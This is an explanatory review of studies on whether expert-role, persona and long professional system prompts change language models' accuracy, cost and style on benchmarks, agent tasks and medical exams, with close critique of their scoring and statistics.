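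MMLU accuracy was 71.6% at baseline, 68.0% with the shortest expert prompt and 66.3% with the longest. The detail in the longer prompts, much of which urges the model to be accurate, evidently didn't help. The figures for individual models differ a great deal:

| Model | Baseline | Blank system prompt | Role matched to subject group | Average of all 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
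| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | Same as baseline | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, Llama base | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, Qwen base | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The baseline here is the model's default system prompt, if it has one. Qwen2.5's default contains the assistant prompt, so the first two figures in its row compare that prompt with an empty one. They differ by 0.4 points across all 14,042 MMLU questions. Chance could produce a gap of that size if the two sets of answers were independent samples, but a paired comparison might distinguish it from zero.

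Matching the role to the subject made little difference. The matched role did better than the average of all twelve roles in two models, worse in two and the same in one.

The result for the "helpful" role changes how to read the table. The shortest version of this role is "You are a helpful assistant", and the longest is a paragraph about being useful, accurate and thorough. The researchers had no expert role for two of MMLU's four subject groups, social sciences and "other", so they used the helpful role for those.

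In Qwen2.5-7B, the whole loss came from social sciences, where accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.1%, and "other", where it fell from 76.4% to 70.7%. Accuracy stayed at 68.3% in the sciences and 63.6% in the humanities, which both had real experts. It is a little surprising that neither score changed, since almost any change to a prompt flips some answers. But on these figures, the description of a helpful assistant lowered Qwen's accuracy, while the expert prompts had no effect on it.

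With the helpful role, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0% on the "other" category, but its social sciences score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Does following instructions crowd out recall?

The researchers explain the losses by dividing tasks into two kinds. Answering MMLU questions depends mainly on facts a model absorbed in its first stage of training, when it learned to continue text, while matching a tone or refusing a harmful request depends on later training in following instructions. On their account, a role prompt pushes the model towards following instructions, which helps with the second kind of task and interferes with the first. They also report larger effects in models that developers have optimised more strongly to follow instructions.

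Some of the data are consistent with this. Matched roles lowered MMLU accuracy in all five models in the table. They also raised the share of harmful requests that models refused, from 60.3% to 67.3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.9% to 62.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions graded by another language model, mathematics and coding scores fell in all three ordinary chat models in the table.

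Other results fit less well. Writing should benefit from a role, but matched roles lowered the writing score in two of those three models. A blank system prompt, which contains no role to follow, also lowered MMLU accuracy in all four models that have a default prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful role was the one closest to the model's default.

These findings suggest another explanation: models do best with the system prompt they saw most often in training, and any replacement costs some accuracy.

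The reasoning models are harder to explain with this theory. They refused almost no harmful requests under any prompt, which the researchers attribute to extra training erasing their earlier safety training. If roles work by strengthening instruction following, both models might be expected to respond weakly. The one built on Llama did, losing 2.6 points on MMLU, but the one built on Qwen lost 18.2. Among the ordinary chat models, Llama instead lost far more than Qwen.

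Answer format remains a strong alternative explanation. The researchers showed each model five solved examples, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter as the answer. Because the model never writes a reply, this method prevents refusals and failures to extract an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the letters reflect what the model knows.

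A model in the role of a careful mathematician may be about to write "Let's check each option", which makes all four answer letters improbable, so a slight preference for one can decide the answer. Llama's 21.8% looks like this kind of failure, because a model that had only lost access to its knowledge would score about 25%, while one that chose the same letter for nearly every question could easily score a few points lower.

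The method suits reasoning models especially poorly because they normally work through a problem before they answer. A low score may only mean that the role disrupted answering without reasoning, which the model would never normally do. Shuffling the options, or letting the model write a full reply to the same questions, would help show whether the role impaired recall or only disrupted the answer format. Measurements inside the model can test the proposed mechanism more directly.

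### Why the two experiments disagree

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert prompts were mostly harmless and sometimes useful. The March 2026 experiment found that they damage accuracy. The designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | March 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, from 2 to 72 billion parameters | Six, mostly 7 to 8 billion parameters |
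| Knowledge questions | MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA | MMLU |
| Other tasks | Mathematics, logic and reading | Open-ended conversation and safety |
| Expert wording | One sentence naming a field | A short label up to a long paragraph |
| Position | Directly before the task instruction | System message |
| Baseline | No role sentence | Default system prompt |
| Scoring of knowledge questions | Answer extracted from a written reply | Most probable letter |
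| How the result is expressed | Share of tasks with a significant change | Change in average accuracy |

The choice of models can't be the main reason the results differ, because both experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first experiment, handwritten experts helped Llama on 18% of tasks and harmed it on 11%, while they helped Qwen on 18% and harmed it on 7%. In the second, Llama lost 22.1 points and Qwen lost 2.7.

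The tasks explain some of the difference. Many of the large gains in the first experiment came from mathematics, where a role can change how much working the model writes out. In physics and engineering, expert prompts tended to lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. MMLU also depends more on recall than MMLU-Pro does, which would fit the theory that roles interfere with recall. But TruthfulQA also has short factual questions, and the fact-checking role improved scores on it in almost every model.

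Prompt length matters less than it might seem. The shortest roles in the March 2026 experiment still came with a loss of 3.6 points. "You are a mathematician" and "You are an expert in math" are also nearly the same prompt.

The remaining differences are the baseline and the scoring. A role in the system message replaces the default prompt, but the default stays in place if the evaluator puts the role before the question in the user message. For Qwen2.5, the first experiment may therefore have added an expert role to the usual assistant prompt, while the second replaced that prompt with another role. Scoring by letter probability measures the model's immediate choice, whereas a written reply gives the model a chance to recover from an awkward start.

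These two differences seem the most likely causes, but neither experiment varied them in a way that could test this. Testing it would require running the same expert sentence in both positions, on the same questions, and scoring the answers both ways.

### Sounding like an expert

Expert prompts remain popular partly because their effect on style is easy to see. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions: a neutral instruction, a general expert prompt, and two versions in which a program chose the most suitable of 38 detailed expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

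| Condition | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Judged accuracy | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by text similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.349 |
| Role chosen by similarity, then by a model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

Every expert condition raised the grade for expertise and lowered the grade for clarity. Judged accuracy changed little, and any change was a decrease. The averages are so close together that, on their own, they suggest the prompts had almost no effect.

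The effect also depended on the type of request. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the best expert condition averaged 4.403 against 4.376 for the neutral instruction. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the neutral instruction scored higher, with 4.435 against 4.319. The two conditions with detailed roles produced longer answers with more caveats and technical terms, which are often welcome in medical advice but make a simple explanation harder to follow.

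The questions have no answer key, so the "accuracy" grades reflect Claude's opinion of each reply and don't measure knowledge. Xiao and colleagues warn that a judge may favour length or professional vocabulary. Such a preference could inflate the gain in expertise. It would also make the flat accuracy grades more notable, because Claude didn't grade the expert answers as more correct despite that bias.

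The March 2026 experiment had the same problem with a model judging its own work. Mistral-7B graded its answers with and without the mathematics role, and graded the role's answers higher in 68 of 100 cases. A larger model from another company graded Mistral's answers to the MT-Bench mathematics questions, and gave them 9.05 out of 10 without the role and 6.10 with it. The researchers found that Mistral had given higher grades to longer, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. They replaced the separate grades with side-by-side comparisons in both orders, and counted a win for the role only if its answer won both times.

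## Experiments with long professional system prompts

The expert prompts covered so far run from one sentence to a paragraph. Some developers now give models several thousand words of professional instructions because they think "You are a chemist" has too little detail to help and a full account of how chemists work would do better. *Scientific Agents*, a September 2026 study by Timothy Kassis, is the most tightly controlled recent test of this idea.

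Kassis works at K-Dense, a company that publishes 503 of these prompts, which it calls profiles. Each covers one profession, and the median length is 2,549 words. Nearly all follow the same ten-section template, including sections on how to frame a problem, which software to use, what usually goes wrong and when the work counts as finished. The bioinformatician's profile, for example, tells the model to state which version of the reference genome it used. K-Dense asks its writers to apply a "swap test", cutting or rewriting any sentence that stays true when another profession's name replaces the original.

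K-Dense's *Your AI Assistant Reasons Like a Generalist. Science Needs a Specialist*, the post that introduced the profiles, says this detail distinguishes a profile from an ordinary expert prompt. It attributes general-purpose models' mistakes in specialist work to poor reasoning, since a model can often define the problem it failed to check for. If so, a profile adds few facts and mainly changes what the model checks. An exam question can measure the benefit only if better checking changes the final answer.

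### Five system prompts and one user message

Kassis put each question to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash under five system prompts. For a neurology question, they were:

| Condition | System prompt |
|---|---|
| Assistant prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Role sentence | The opening line of the neurologist profile, which names the profession and its subfields |
| General guide | About 18,000 characters of advice on scientific rigour, under the same ten headings, with no field named |
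| Unrelated profile | The full profile of a quantum computing scientist |
| Matched profile | The full profile of a neurologist |

Comparing the matched profile with the assistant prompt measures the total effect of loading a profile, which is what a user would want to know. This comparison can't identify the cause, because the role, length, layout and advice all change together. Comparing the matched profile with the role sentence isolates the effect of the thousands of words after the opening line. Comparing it with the general guide tests whether advice written for one field helps more than advice that suits any scientist.

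The unrelated profile comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise. Kassis paired each matched profile with the profile closest to it in length from another scientific domain, and the median difference in length was 0.05%. If both profiles beat the assistant prompt by the same amount, the likely reason would be length or layout. The control is imperfect because some of the "unrelated" professions are fairly close to the subject of the questions. For example, blood-disease questions came with the profile of a regenerative medicine scientist.

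For each question, the user message was the same in every condition. It contained the question and an instruction to end with a line giving the answer in a fixed format. Evaluators sometimes put such instructions in the system prompt instead, so changing the prompt also removes them. The scoring program failed to find an answer in at most 2.3% of responses for any task and condition, so these failures could not have hidden a large effect.

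### No gain in accuracy

The sample had 4,531 questions from nine tasks, and 4,488 of them received a response under all five prompts. Besides SuperGPQA, the tasks include multiple-choice science questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard expert-written questions), difficult medical questions from MedXpertQA, and BioProBench tasks that test whether a model understands laboratory protocols. The model could not use tools.

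| Task | Questions | Matched profile | Assistant prompt | Matched minus assistant, in points (95% interval) | Role sentence | General guide | Unrelated profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 1,193 | 72.2% | 71.4% | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.1) | 71.7% | 72.7% | 72.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 385 | 41.3% | 42.1% | −0.8 (−3.1 to +1.7) | 43.9% | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 400 | 64.5% | 66.8% | −2.2 (−4.5 to −0.3) | 65.2% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
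| ChemBench (chemistry) | 485 | 92.2% | 93.0% | −0.8 (−2.2 to +0.5) | 92.8% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| SciKnowEval (four sciences) | 588 | 85.4% | 86.1% | −0.7 (−2.1 to +1.0) | 85.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| ClimaQA (climate science) | 448 | 83.3% | 82.4% | +0.9 (−0.9 to +2.7) | 81.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| BioProBench, questions | 296 | 74.7% | 76.0% | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | 74.0% | 75.7% | 74.0% |
| BioProBench, finding errors | 399 | 68.9% | 70.2% | −1.3 (−4.8 to +2.3) | 72.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
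| BioProBench, ordering steps | 294 | 66.0% | 66.3% | −0.3 (−4.1 to +3.4) | 66.7% | 67.7% | 65.6% |

Averaged over the nine tasks, the matched profile scored 0.6 points below the assistant prompt, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. The interval includes zero, but it makes even a half-point average gain unlikely with this model and these tasks. The matched profile also averaged 0.5 points below the role sentence, 0.9 below the general guide and 0.3 below the unrelated profile, which was of similar length but written for an unrelated profession.

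On SuperGPQA, the matched profile turned 43 wrong answers into right ones and 34 right answers into wrong ones, a change on 6.5% of the questions. Kassis also ran a 280-question subset three times, and two runs with the same assistant prompt differed on 7.4% of the questions on average. Replacing a five-word prompt with one of several thousand words therefore changed about the same share of results as rerunning the same prompt.

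MedXpertQA is the only task where the interval for this comparison excludes zero, and the score there was lower with the profile. The loss comes from few questions, since the model gained 13 correct answers with the profile and lost 22. The interval also excludes zero only when the calculation groups questions by body system. Kassis compared the matched profile with each of the other four prompts on all nine tasks, which makes 36 comparisons. Four intervals excluded zero, where chance alone would produce about two, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So the evidence that a medical profile harms medical answers is weak. A closer match between profile and question didn't help. The estimated loss was 4.2 points where an exact specialist profile existed and 0.9 where Kassis had to use a broader one, though the two groups also covered different topics.

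These small differences contrast with the larger MMLU losses in Hu, Rostami and Thomason's *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026), where longer roles lowered accuracy more. The typical K-Dense profile is about thirty times as long as their longest role, so if length itself interfered with recall, Gemini should have lost far more than it did. But Hu and colleagues tested much smaller models and scored the most probable answer letter, whereas Gemini could reason before answering. The contrast fits the suspicion that much of the loss they measured came from the scoring method.

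### More text for the same answers

The matched profile made Gemini write 1.5 to 2.3 times as many output tokens per question, including its reasoning. On SuperGPQA, the average rose from 1,360 to 2,390 tokens. In the repeated runs, the median number of reasoning tokens rose from about 600 to 1,300, although Kassis had requested the same reasoning level throughout. The model got nearly the same number of questions right despite reasoning about twice as long. OpenAI's figures for o3-mini showed that more reasoning can raise scores on hard questions.

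The extra output had little to do with expertise. Outputs on SuperGPQA were 2,403 tokens long with the general guide and 2,219 with the unrelated profile, but only 1,547 with the role sentence. Xiao and colleagues likewise concluded that detailed roles change how a model writes more reliably than they improve its abilities.

Cost rose faster than output because every call also included the profile, which added 4,281 to 5,573 input tokens. At list prices, a SuperGPQA answer cost 0.54 cents with the assistant prompt and 1.27 cents with the matched profile. Across the nine tasks, each successful call cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. The increase was largest on tasks with short answers, where the profile makes up most of the text.

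### When failed calls count as wrong answers

Kassis called Gemini through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Some calls returned a provider error instead of an answer. On the first pass through SuperGPQA, this happened in 27.9% of calls with the assistant prompt, 14.3% with the role sentence and 1.2% with the matched profile.

If an evaluation program marked missing answers as wrong, the assistant prompt would score 54.0% and the matched profile 71.6%. The role sentence alone would appear to add almost ten points. Professional expertise can't explain the matched profile's higher score, because the two controls, the general guide and the unrelated profile, would score 72.2% and 71.9%.

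Discarding the failed calls is also misleading. Kassis's counts allow a comparison of three ways to treat them:

| Treatment of failed calls on SuperGPQA | Assistant prompt | Matched profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 648 of 1,200 (54.0%) | 859 of 1,200 (71.6%) | +17.6 points |
| Leave them out | 648 of 865 (74.9%) | 859 of 1,186 (72.4%) | −2.5 points |
| Retry them, then score the questions answered under all five prompts | 852 of 1,193 (71.4%) | 861 of 1,193 (72.2%) | +0.8 points |

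In the middle row, the assistant prompt scores higher because the two conditions no longer cover the same questions. That row leaves out the assistant prompt's failures, which were mostly on harder questions. If the first-pass answers carried over unchanged, the assistant prompt got 75% of its first 865 answers right but only about 62% of the 328 that arrived after a retry. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a test of human-written puzzles, where dropping the questions that timed out inflated the scores of slow models.

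Kassis also compared the prompts using only the 820 questions that got an answer on the first try under all five. The assistant prompt produced 621 correct answers and the matched profile 623.

After retries, 42 questions across the nine tasks still had no response under the assistant prompt, while none were missing under the matched profile. Counting those 42 as wrong changes the average difference from −0.6 to −0.1 points. They make up less than 1% of the sample, but the difference is so small that even a few missing answers can change it noticeably.

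The cause of the failures is unclear. Kassis suggests that prompt length may affect how the service streams or groups requests under heavy load. The pattern might not appear with another provider or in another week.

A provider error is not evidence of what a model knows, but other missing answers are harder to classify. A model may refuse or reach its output limit before answering, and a system prompt can make either more likely. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which tested successive OpenAI models, retried requests that failed because of provider errors until they succeeded and reported the error rate separately, but counted refusals, cut-off responses and unreadable answers as failures. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which compared companies that host the same model, took a similar approach to tasks carried out with software tools. It reran 71 attempts that had ended in a confirmed provider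 error but kept 47 timeouts as failures, because removing them would have meant selecting attempts by their outcome.

Provider errors are often too rare to affect results. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), testing-software errors, including exhausted API quotas, made up 0.1% of 5,823 failed attempts. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when errors are frequent and more common under one prompt than another, as they were in Kassis's first pass.

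### A long prompt in a fixed budget

Kassis also tested profiles on an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. The 60 test problems came from BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic introduced in *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026). Each consists of a biological dataset with the identifying details removed and a question that requires analysing it.

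Over three runs, the agent solved 56.7% of the problems with the assistant prompt and 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile. This 10-point drop has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 16.7 points, but it varied a lot between runs, at 11.7, 18.3 and zero points.

Each attempt had a limit of 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens. The token count included everything the model read and wrote at every turn, and an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model each turn, system prompt included:

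total tokens = Σ over turns t of (S + hₜ + oₜ)

Here S is the length of the system prompt, hₜ the conversation so far and oₜ the new output. Lengthening the system prompt by ΔS adds ΔS tokens at every turn, or T × ΔS over T turns. A typical profile of about 4,800 tokens uses 96,000 tokens over 20 turns, or 16% of the budget, and 40% of the budget over 50 turns.

The measured totals fit this arithmetic. In the first run, the agent averaged about 258,000 tokens with the assistant prompt and 346,000 with the profile, and took 20 to 21 turns in both conditions. The difference is roughly 4,200 tokens per turn, close to the length of a profile, so resending the prompt could account for nearly all of it. The averages are only approximate, however, because the limit cut some attempts short.

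Over all three runs, the agent hit a limit in 61 of 180 attempts with the assistant prompt and in 88 of 180 with the profile. It solved the problem in 102 attempts with the assistant prompt and 84 with the profile. Among attempts that finished within the limits, its success rate was slightly higher with the profile, at 91% (84 of 92) against 86% (102 of 119). This doesn't show that the profile improved the analysis, because attempts that finish tend to be on easier problems, and fewer finished with the profile.

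The 10-point loss does affect someone who works under such a budget, but it is poor evidence that the profile made the model less knowledgeable. A limit that excluded the system prompt, or counted only new output, might have given a different result. Kassis ran the general guide once on these problems. In that run, the model solved 60.0% with the assistant prompt, 55.0% with the general guide and 48.3% with the profile. With 60 problems and a single run, those gaps are too uncertain to separate the effect of length from that of the professional content.

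Programmers use similar files to describe a software project to a coding agent, and the results are no more encouraging. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, reports that the files did not generally raise the share of tasks solved and increased running costs by over 20% on average. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents, although the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. Most of the agents' failures were in writing the code, which more knowledge of the project would not have fixed.

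### When extra instructions do help

Long prompts can help when they add useful instructions. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) includes a length control for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on a test of whether models call software functions correctly over several turns. The model scored 22.9% with the default prompt. It scored 23.6% when the same prompt was pasted in twice, which raised the average input from 228 to 452 tokens. With added instructions for the task, it scored 37.5%, and that prompt was almost the same length as the doubled one.

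The researchers ran each version only once, but the 14-point gap is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of this test, which can reach three points. The instructions covered how to carry out the task that the test scores, whereas a profession-wide profile is mostly advice about other problems. For example, a checklist on reporting results does little to help a model answer a multiple-choice question about epilepsy.

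### Limits of the Scientific Agents study

Kassis tested one model, at a low reasoning setting, in one harness (the program that sends the questions and manages the tools). Other models might respond differently to long prompts. Harnesses also differ in what they add to the prompt. Sharma and colleagues ran some of their models through a harness that put about 7,500 characters of its own system prompt before every question, and they could not remove this text. In such a harness, a model given a short assistant prompt would still receive a long system prompt.

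The study did not test accuracy without a system prompt. If all five prompts had raised accuracy by a point, or all had lowered it by a point, the comparisons among them would look the same. The results therefore show that a long profile is no better than "You are a helpful assistant", but not whether that sentence affects accuracy.

Kassis works for K-Dense, which makes the profiles. This would be more worrying if the study had found that they work. K-Dense reports the negative result plainly in its *Publications*, including the 10-point loss on the bioinformatics problems. A bigger problem is that only the profiles are public, and without the sampled questions, the model's responses and the scoring code, nobody outside the company can recalculate the figures.

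### Three prompts for a drug-discovery agent

An earlier study, *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery* (van Weesep, Genheden and colleagues, 2025), changed the system prompt of chemistry agents across several models to test whether developers can replace one part of such an agent without redesigning the rest. It covered seven models, including GPT-4o, two Claude models and two Llama models. The models had 17 chemistry tools and answered 26 questions, such as how many rotatable bonds a molecule has.

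The experiment compared three system prompts. The default came with the agent software and contained worked examples unrelated to chemistry, including one that raises the Pope's age to the power 0.36. A "clean" version left out the irrelevant examples. A "relevant" version replaced the general instructions with ones about computational chemistry and added suitable examples. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100.

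None of the prompts did best on every question. The default prompt did best on some, including the molecular weight of an unusual compound and whether testosterone is aromatic, and worst on others, including how many atoms a water molecule has. The prompts' effects also differed between models, even within the Claude and Llama families. Van Weesep and colleagues concluded that improving a prompt for one question can worsen the answers to another.

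That conclusion goes a little further than the data. If the three prompts were equally good and the scores varied by chance, each would still come out best on about a third of the questions, much like the pattern the researchers found. They describe the prompt comparison as an initial experiment and report no significance test for it. GPT-4o also graded its own answers along with those of the other models. The results don't show that chemistry instructions reliably help a chemistry agent, but establishing that particular questions or models need different prompts would take many more questions, each repeated under every prompt.

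## Prompt comparisons in studies of medical examinations

Doctors and medical educators have also compared prompts, usually in studies of whether a chatbot can pass a particular exam. They mostly use commercial models and a few hundred real exam questions, whereas many of the controlled experiments used thousands of questions. Their prompts also tend to differ in several ways at once. For example, a prompt may add a role together with a request for reasoning or a different answer format, so a change in the score has several possible causes.

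Many medical studies do not compare prompts. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 61% of studies did not report a baseline without the prompt. Other studies give every model the same role. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* tests models on a Chinese radiation oncology exam, and every prompt describes the model as a radiation oncologist preparing for that exam. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how well each model follows complex clinical instructions.

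### What changes along with the role

*Comparative performance of GPT-4 ... in ophthalmology question answering* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 multiple-choice questions from a training question bank. Each model answered every question three times under each of two prompts, in a new chat each time. The simple prompt asked for the single best answer and the reasoning. The expert prompt began "You are an ophthalmology expert with advanced knowledge" and also asked for one answer with reasoning.

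| Model | Simple prompt | Expert prompt | p-value | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 68.9% | 0.382 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 0.959 | 0.668 |
| o3 | 78.8% | 79.7% | 0.684 | 0.966 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 74.2% | 0.914 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.7% | 82.8% | 0.658 | 0.860 |

No model's accuracy changed by more than two points, and four of the five scored slightly lower when prompted to act as experts. Kappa is 1 when a model gives the same answer every time and about 0 when its answers agree no more often than they would by chance.

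The expert prompt ended with a further instruction: "You must provide an answer and may not remain silent." This could prevent refusals like those Basil and colleagues saw when the expert role didn't match the questions, and so could hide some harm caused by the role. That seems unlikely to matter much here, because the role matched the questions. Both prompts asked for reasoning, so that request at least doesn't confound the effect of the role.

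*Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* (Hsieh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on a medical school's midterm and final exams, listed as 100 items each. In one condition, the models received only the question. In the other, the prompt both assigned a role ("You are an expert medical educator") and asked the models to answer concisely and justify their reasoning step by step. The scores below are averages of five runs. The paper calls the last two models GPT-4o1-mini and GPT-4o1, which are apparently o1-mini and o1.

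| Model | Midterm, question only | Midterm, with prompt | Final, question only | Final, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 69.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.4% | 84.6% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| o1-mini | 90.8% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| o1 | 91.8% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

On the midterm, GPT-3.5 gained 10.6 points and GPT-4 gained 3.2, while the later models gained a point at most. Any part of the prompt could have produced the gains in the two earlier models. For example, GPT-3.5 may have reached better answers by working through problems step by step, and being concise may have helped it finish within the limit of 512 tokens per reply.

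The marking scheme is another possible explanation. Only 40 of every 100 items were multiple choice. Another 20 were clinical cases, in which reviewers marked the justification as well as the diagnosis and treatment plan. A model told to justify its reasoning could earn marks for justification without knowing more medicine.

In one experiment with small models, a physician role seemed to lower accuracy substantially. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three medical question sets. On the American licensing questions, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored 48.0% with its best prompt and 26.5% when told that it was a physician taking the exam.

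The physician prompt ended with "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):", whereas the original prompt told the model to reply with only the letter. Hariprasad also cut off every response after 10 tokens. In the published example, Phi-3 Mini as a physician begins "The correct answer is A", which uses half the limit before reaching the letter. If the opening were slightly longer, the response would be cut off before the letter and counted as wrong. Over all five prompts, 10.5% of Phi-3 Mini's responses to these questions (about 105 of 1,000) had no valid answer. If most of those came from the physician prompt, they could account for the whole gap.

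The result for the prompt labelled "formal" supports this explanation. That prompt began "You are a medical expert" but kept the instruction to reply with only the letter, and Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5% with it, the same as with the original prompt. The expert role therefore did not lower this model's score on these questions when the prompt also gave a clear answer format.

Hariprasad concludes that roleplay prompts lowered accuracy in every model and on every question set, but the results include clear exceptions. On PubMedQA, where models answer yes, no or maybe from a research abstract, Llama 3.2 had its best score, 65.0%, with the physician prompt. On the licensing questions, it scored 47.0% with the physician prompt and 47.5% with the original prompt.

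*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and rearranged sentences in samples of 100 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Such rewording can change the question's meaning, whereas adding a role leaves the question intact, so any change in the answer comes from the surrounding text. One of Alkaeed's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope", the instrument.

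Rearranging the sentences lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to 93–95% across the five models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The paper describes these figures as accuracy in its conclusion, but defines them in its methods as the proportion of valid responses. They are evidence that rewording can disrupt a model's output, but they don't measure how many more questions the models got wrong or the effect of roles.

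### Studies that change little except the role

Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest medical test of roles in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and four sizes of Qwen2.5 on three sets of 1,273, 4,183 and 1,083 medical exam questions. Seven role prompts described different kinds of doctors, from a medical student to an expert. The neutral prompt asked for the most appropriate answer, and a control replaced the role with an irrelevant sentence such as "This is a sentence."

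On the two larger sets, accuracy with a role stayed within two points of accuracy with the neutral prompt or the irrelevant sentence. On the smallest set, the roles made almost no difference. Most statistical tests showed no significant effect. The role prompts described each doctor's background and behaviour as well as the job title, but they did not add a new answer format or a request for step-by-step reasoning.

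Giving the model a more senior role didn't help either. On the American licensing questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% when prompted as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor. Qwen2.5-72B scored 72.3% and 70.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.4% and 89.8%.

In a Polish study, *Can ChatGPT pass the polish national medical specialization examination*, Maciąg, Bujak and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT five official orthopaedics exams of 120 questions each, telling it to act as a professor, a specialist or a resident (a doctor still in specialist training). The study had no condition without a role, so it allows comparisons only between roles and can't show whether assigning one helps.

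ChatGPT averaged 81% across all exams and roles, with scores on single exams ranging from 68.33% to 85.83%. The resident role was the most consistent and had the highest score on several exams. Results for the specialist role differed significantly from those for the professor role (p = 0.016) and the resident role (p < 0.001), but the professor and resident roles did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.208).

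This would be good evidence that a job title can matter if the prompts differed only in the role. Maciąg and colleagues state that the instructions were otherwise identical, but they also describe the professor prompt as "structured and detailed", the specialist prompt as "concise and focused" and the resident prompt as "more basic". If those descriptions refer to the wording, the prompts differed in more than the role.

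A bigger problem is that the researchers uploaded each exam as a single file and ran each role once per exam, so the whole study consists of 15 chats. One error in a chat, such as ChatGPT misreading part of the file, can affect many answers, but the researchers used McNemar's test, which treats every question as independent. In the lowest-scoring chat, ChatGPT answered about 15 fewer questions correctly than average. If that chat was one of the specialist's five, it alone would have lowered that role's overall score by 2.5 points. Repeating each chat several times would show whether the specialist role really does worse.

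The exact model is also uncertain, because the paper calls it ChatGPT-4 in some places and "the advanced reasoning model available at the time of testing" in another.

### What a difference of three questions can show

Small exams make modest differences hard to interpret, even when the prompts are well controlled. *Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese* (Abrantes, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 148 questions from Portugal's 2023 exam for entry to specialist training. The five prompts ranged from the bare question to one the model wrote for itself. None assigned a role, and all required the same final answer format. Each model answered every question five times under each prompt.

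| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 128 (86.49%) | 116 (78.38%) |
| Brief instruction | 131 (88.51%) | 118 (79.73%) |
| Long instruction | 129 (87.16%) | 117 (79.05%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 132 (89.19%) | 116 (78.38%) |
| Prompt written by the model | 123 (83.11%) | 106 (71.62%) |

The brief instruction raised GPT-4o's score from 86.49% to 88.51%, a net gain of only three correct answers. Two were in general medicine and one was in psychiatry. Psychiatry had only 15 questions, so one more correct answer raised its score from 73.33% to 80%.

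McNemar's test shows how little three questions can establish. If the brief instruction made no difference, each question that only one of the two prompts got right would be equally likely to favour either prompt, like a coin toss. The strongest possible case is that GPT-4o gained three questions and lost none:

p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

The calculation includes a factor of 2 because three losses would have been as surprising as three gains. If GPT-4o instead gained four questions and lost one, the p-value would be 0.375. A net gain of three questions can't bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, whatever the mix of gains and losses. With no losses, GPT-4o would have to gain six questions, or 4.1 points, to get below it.

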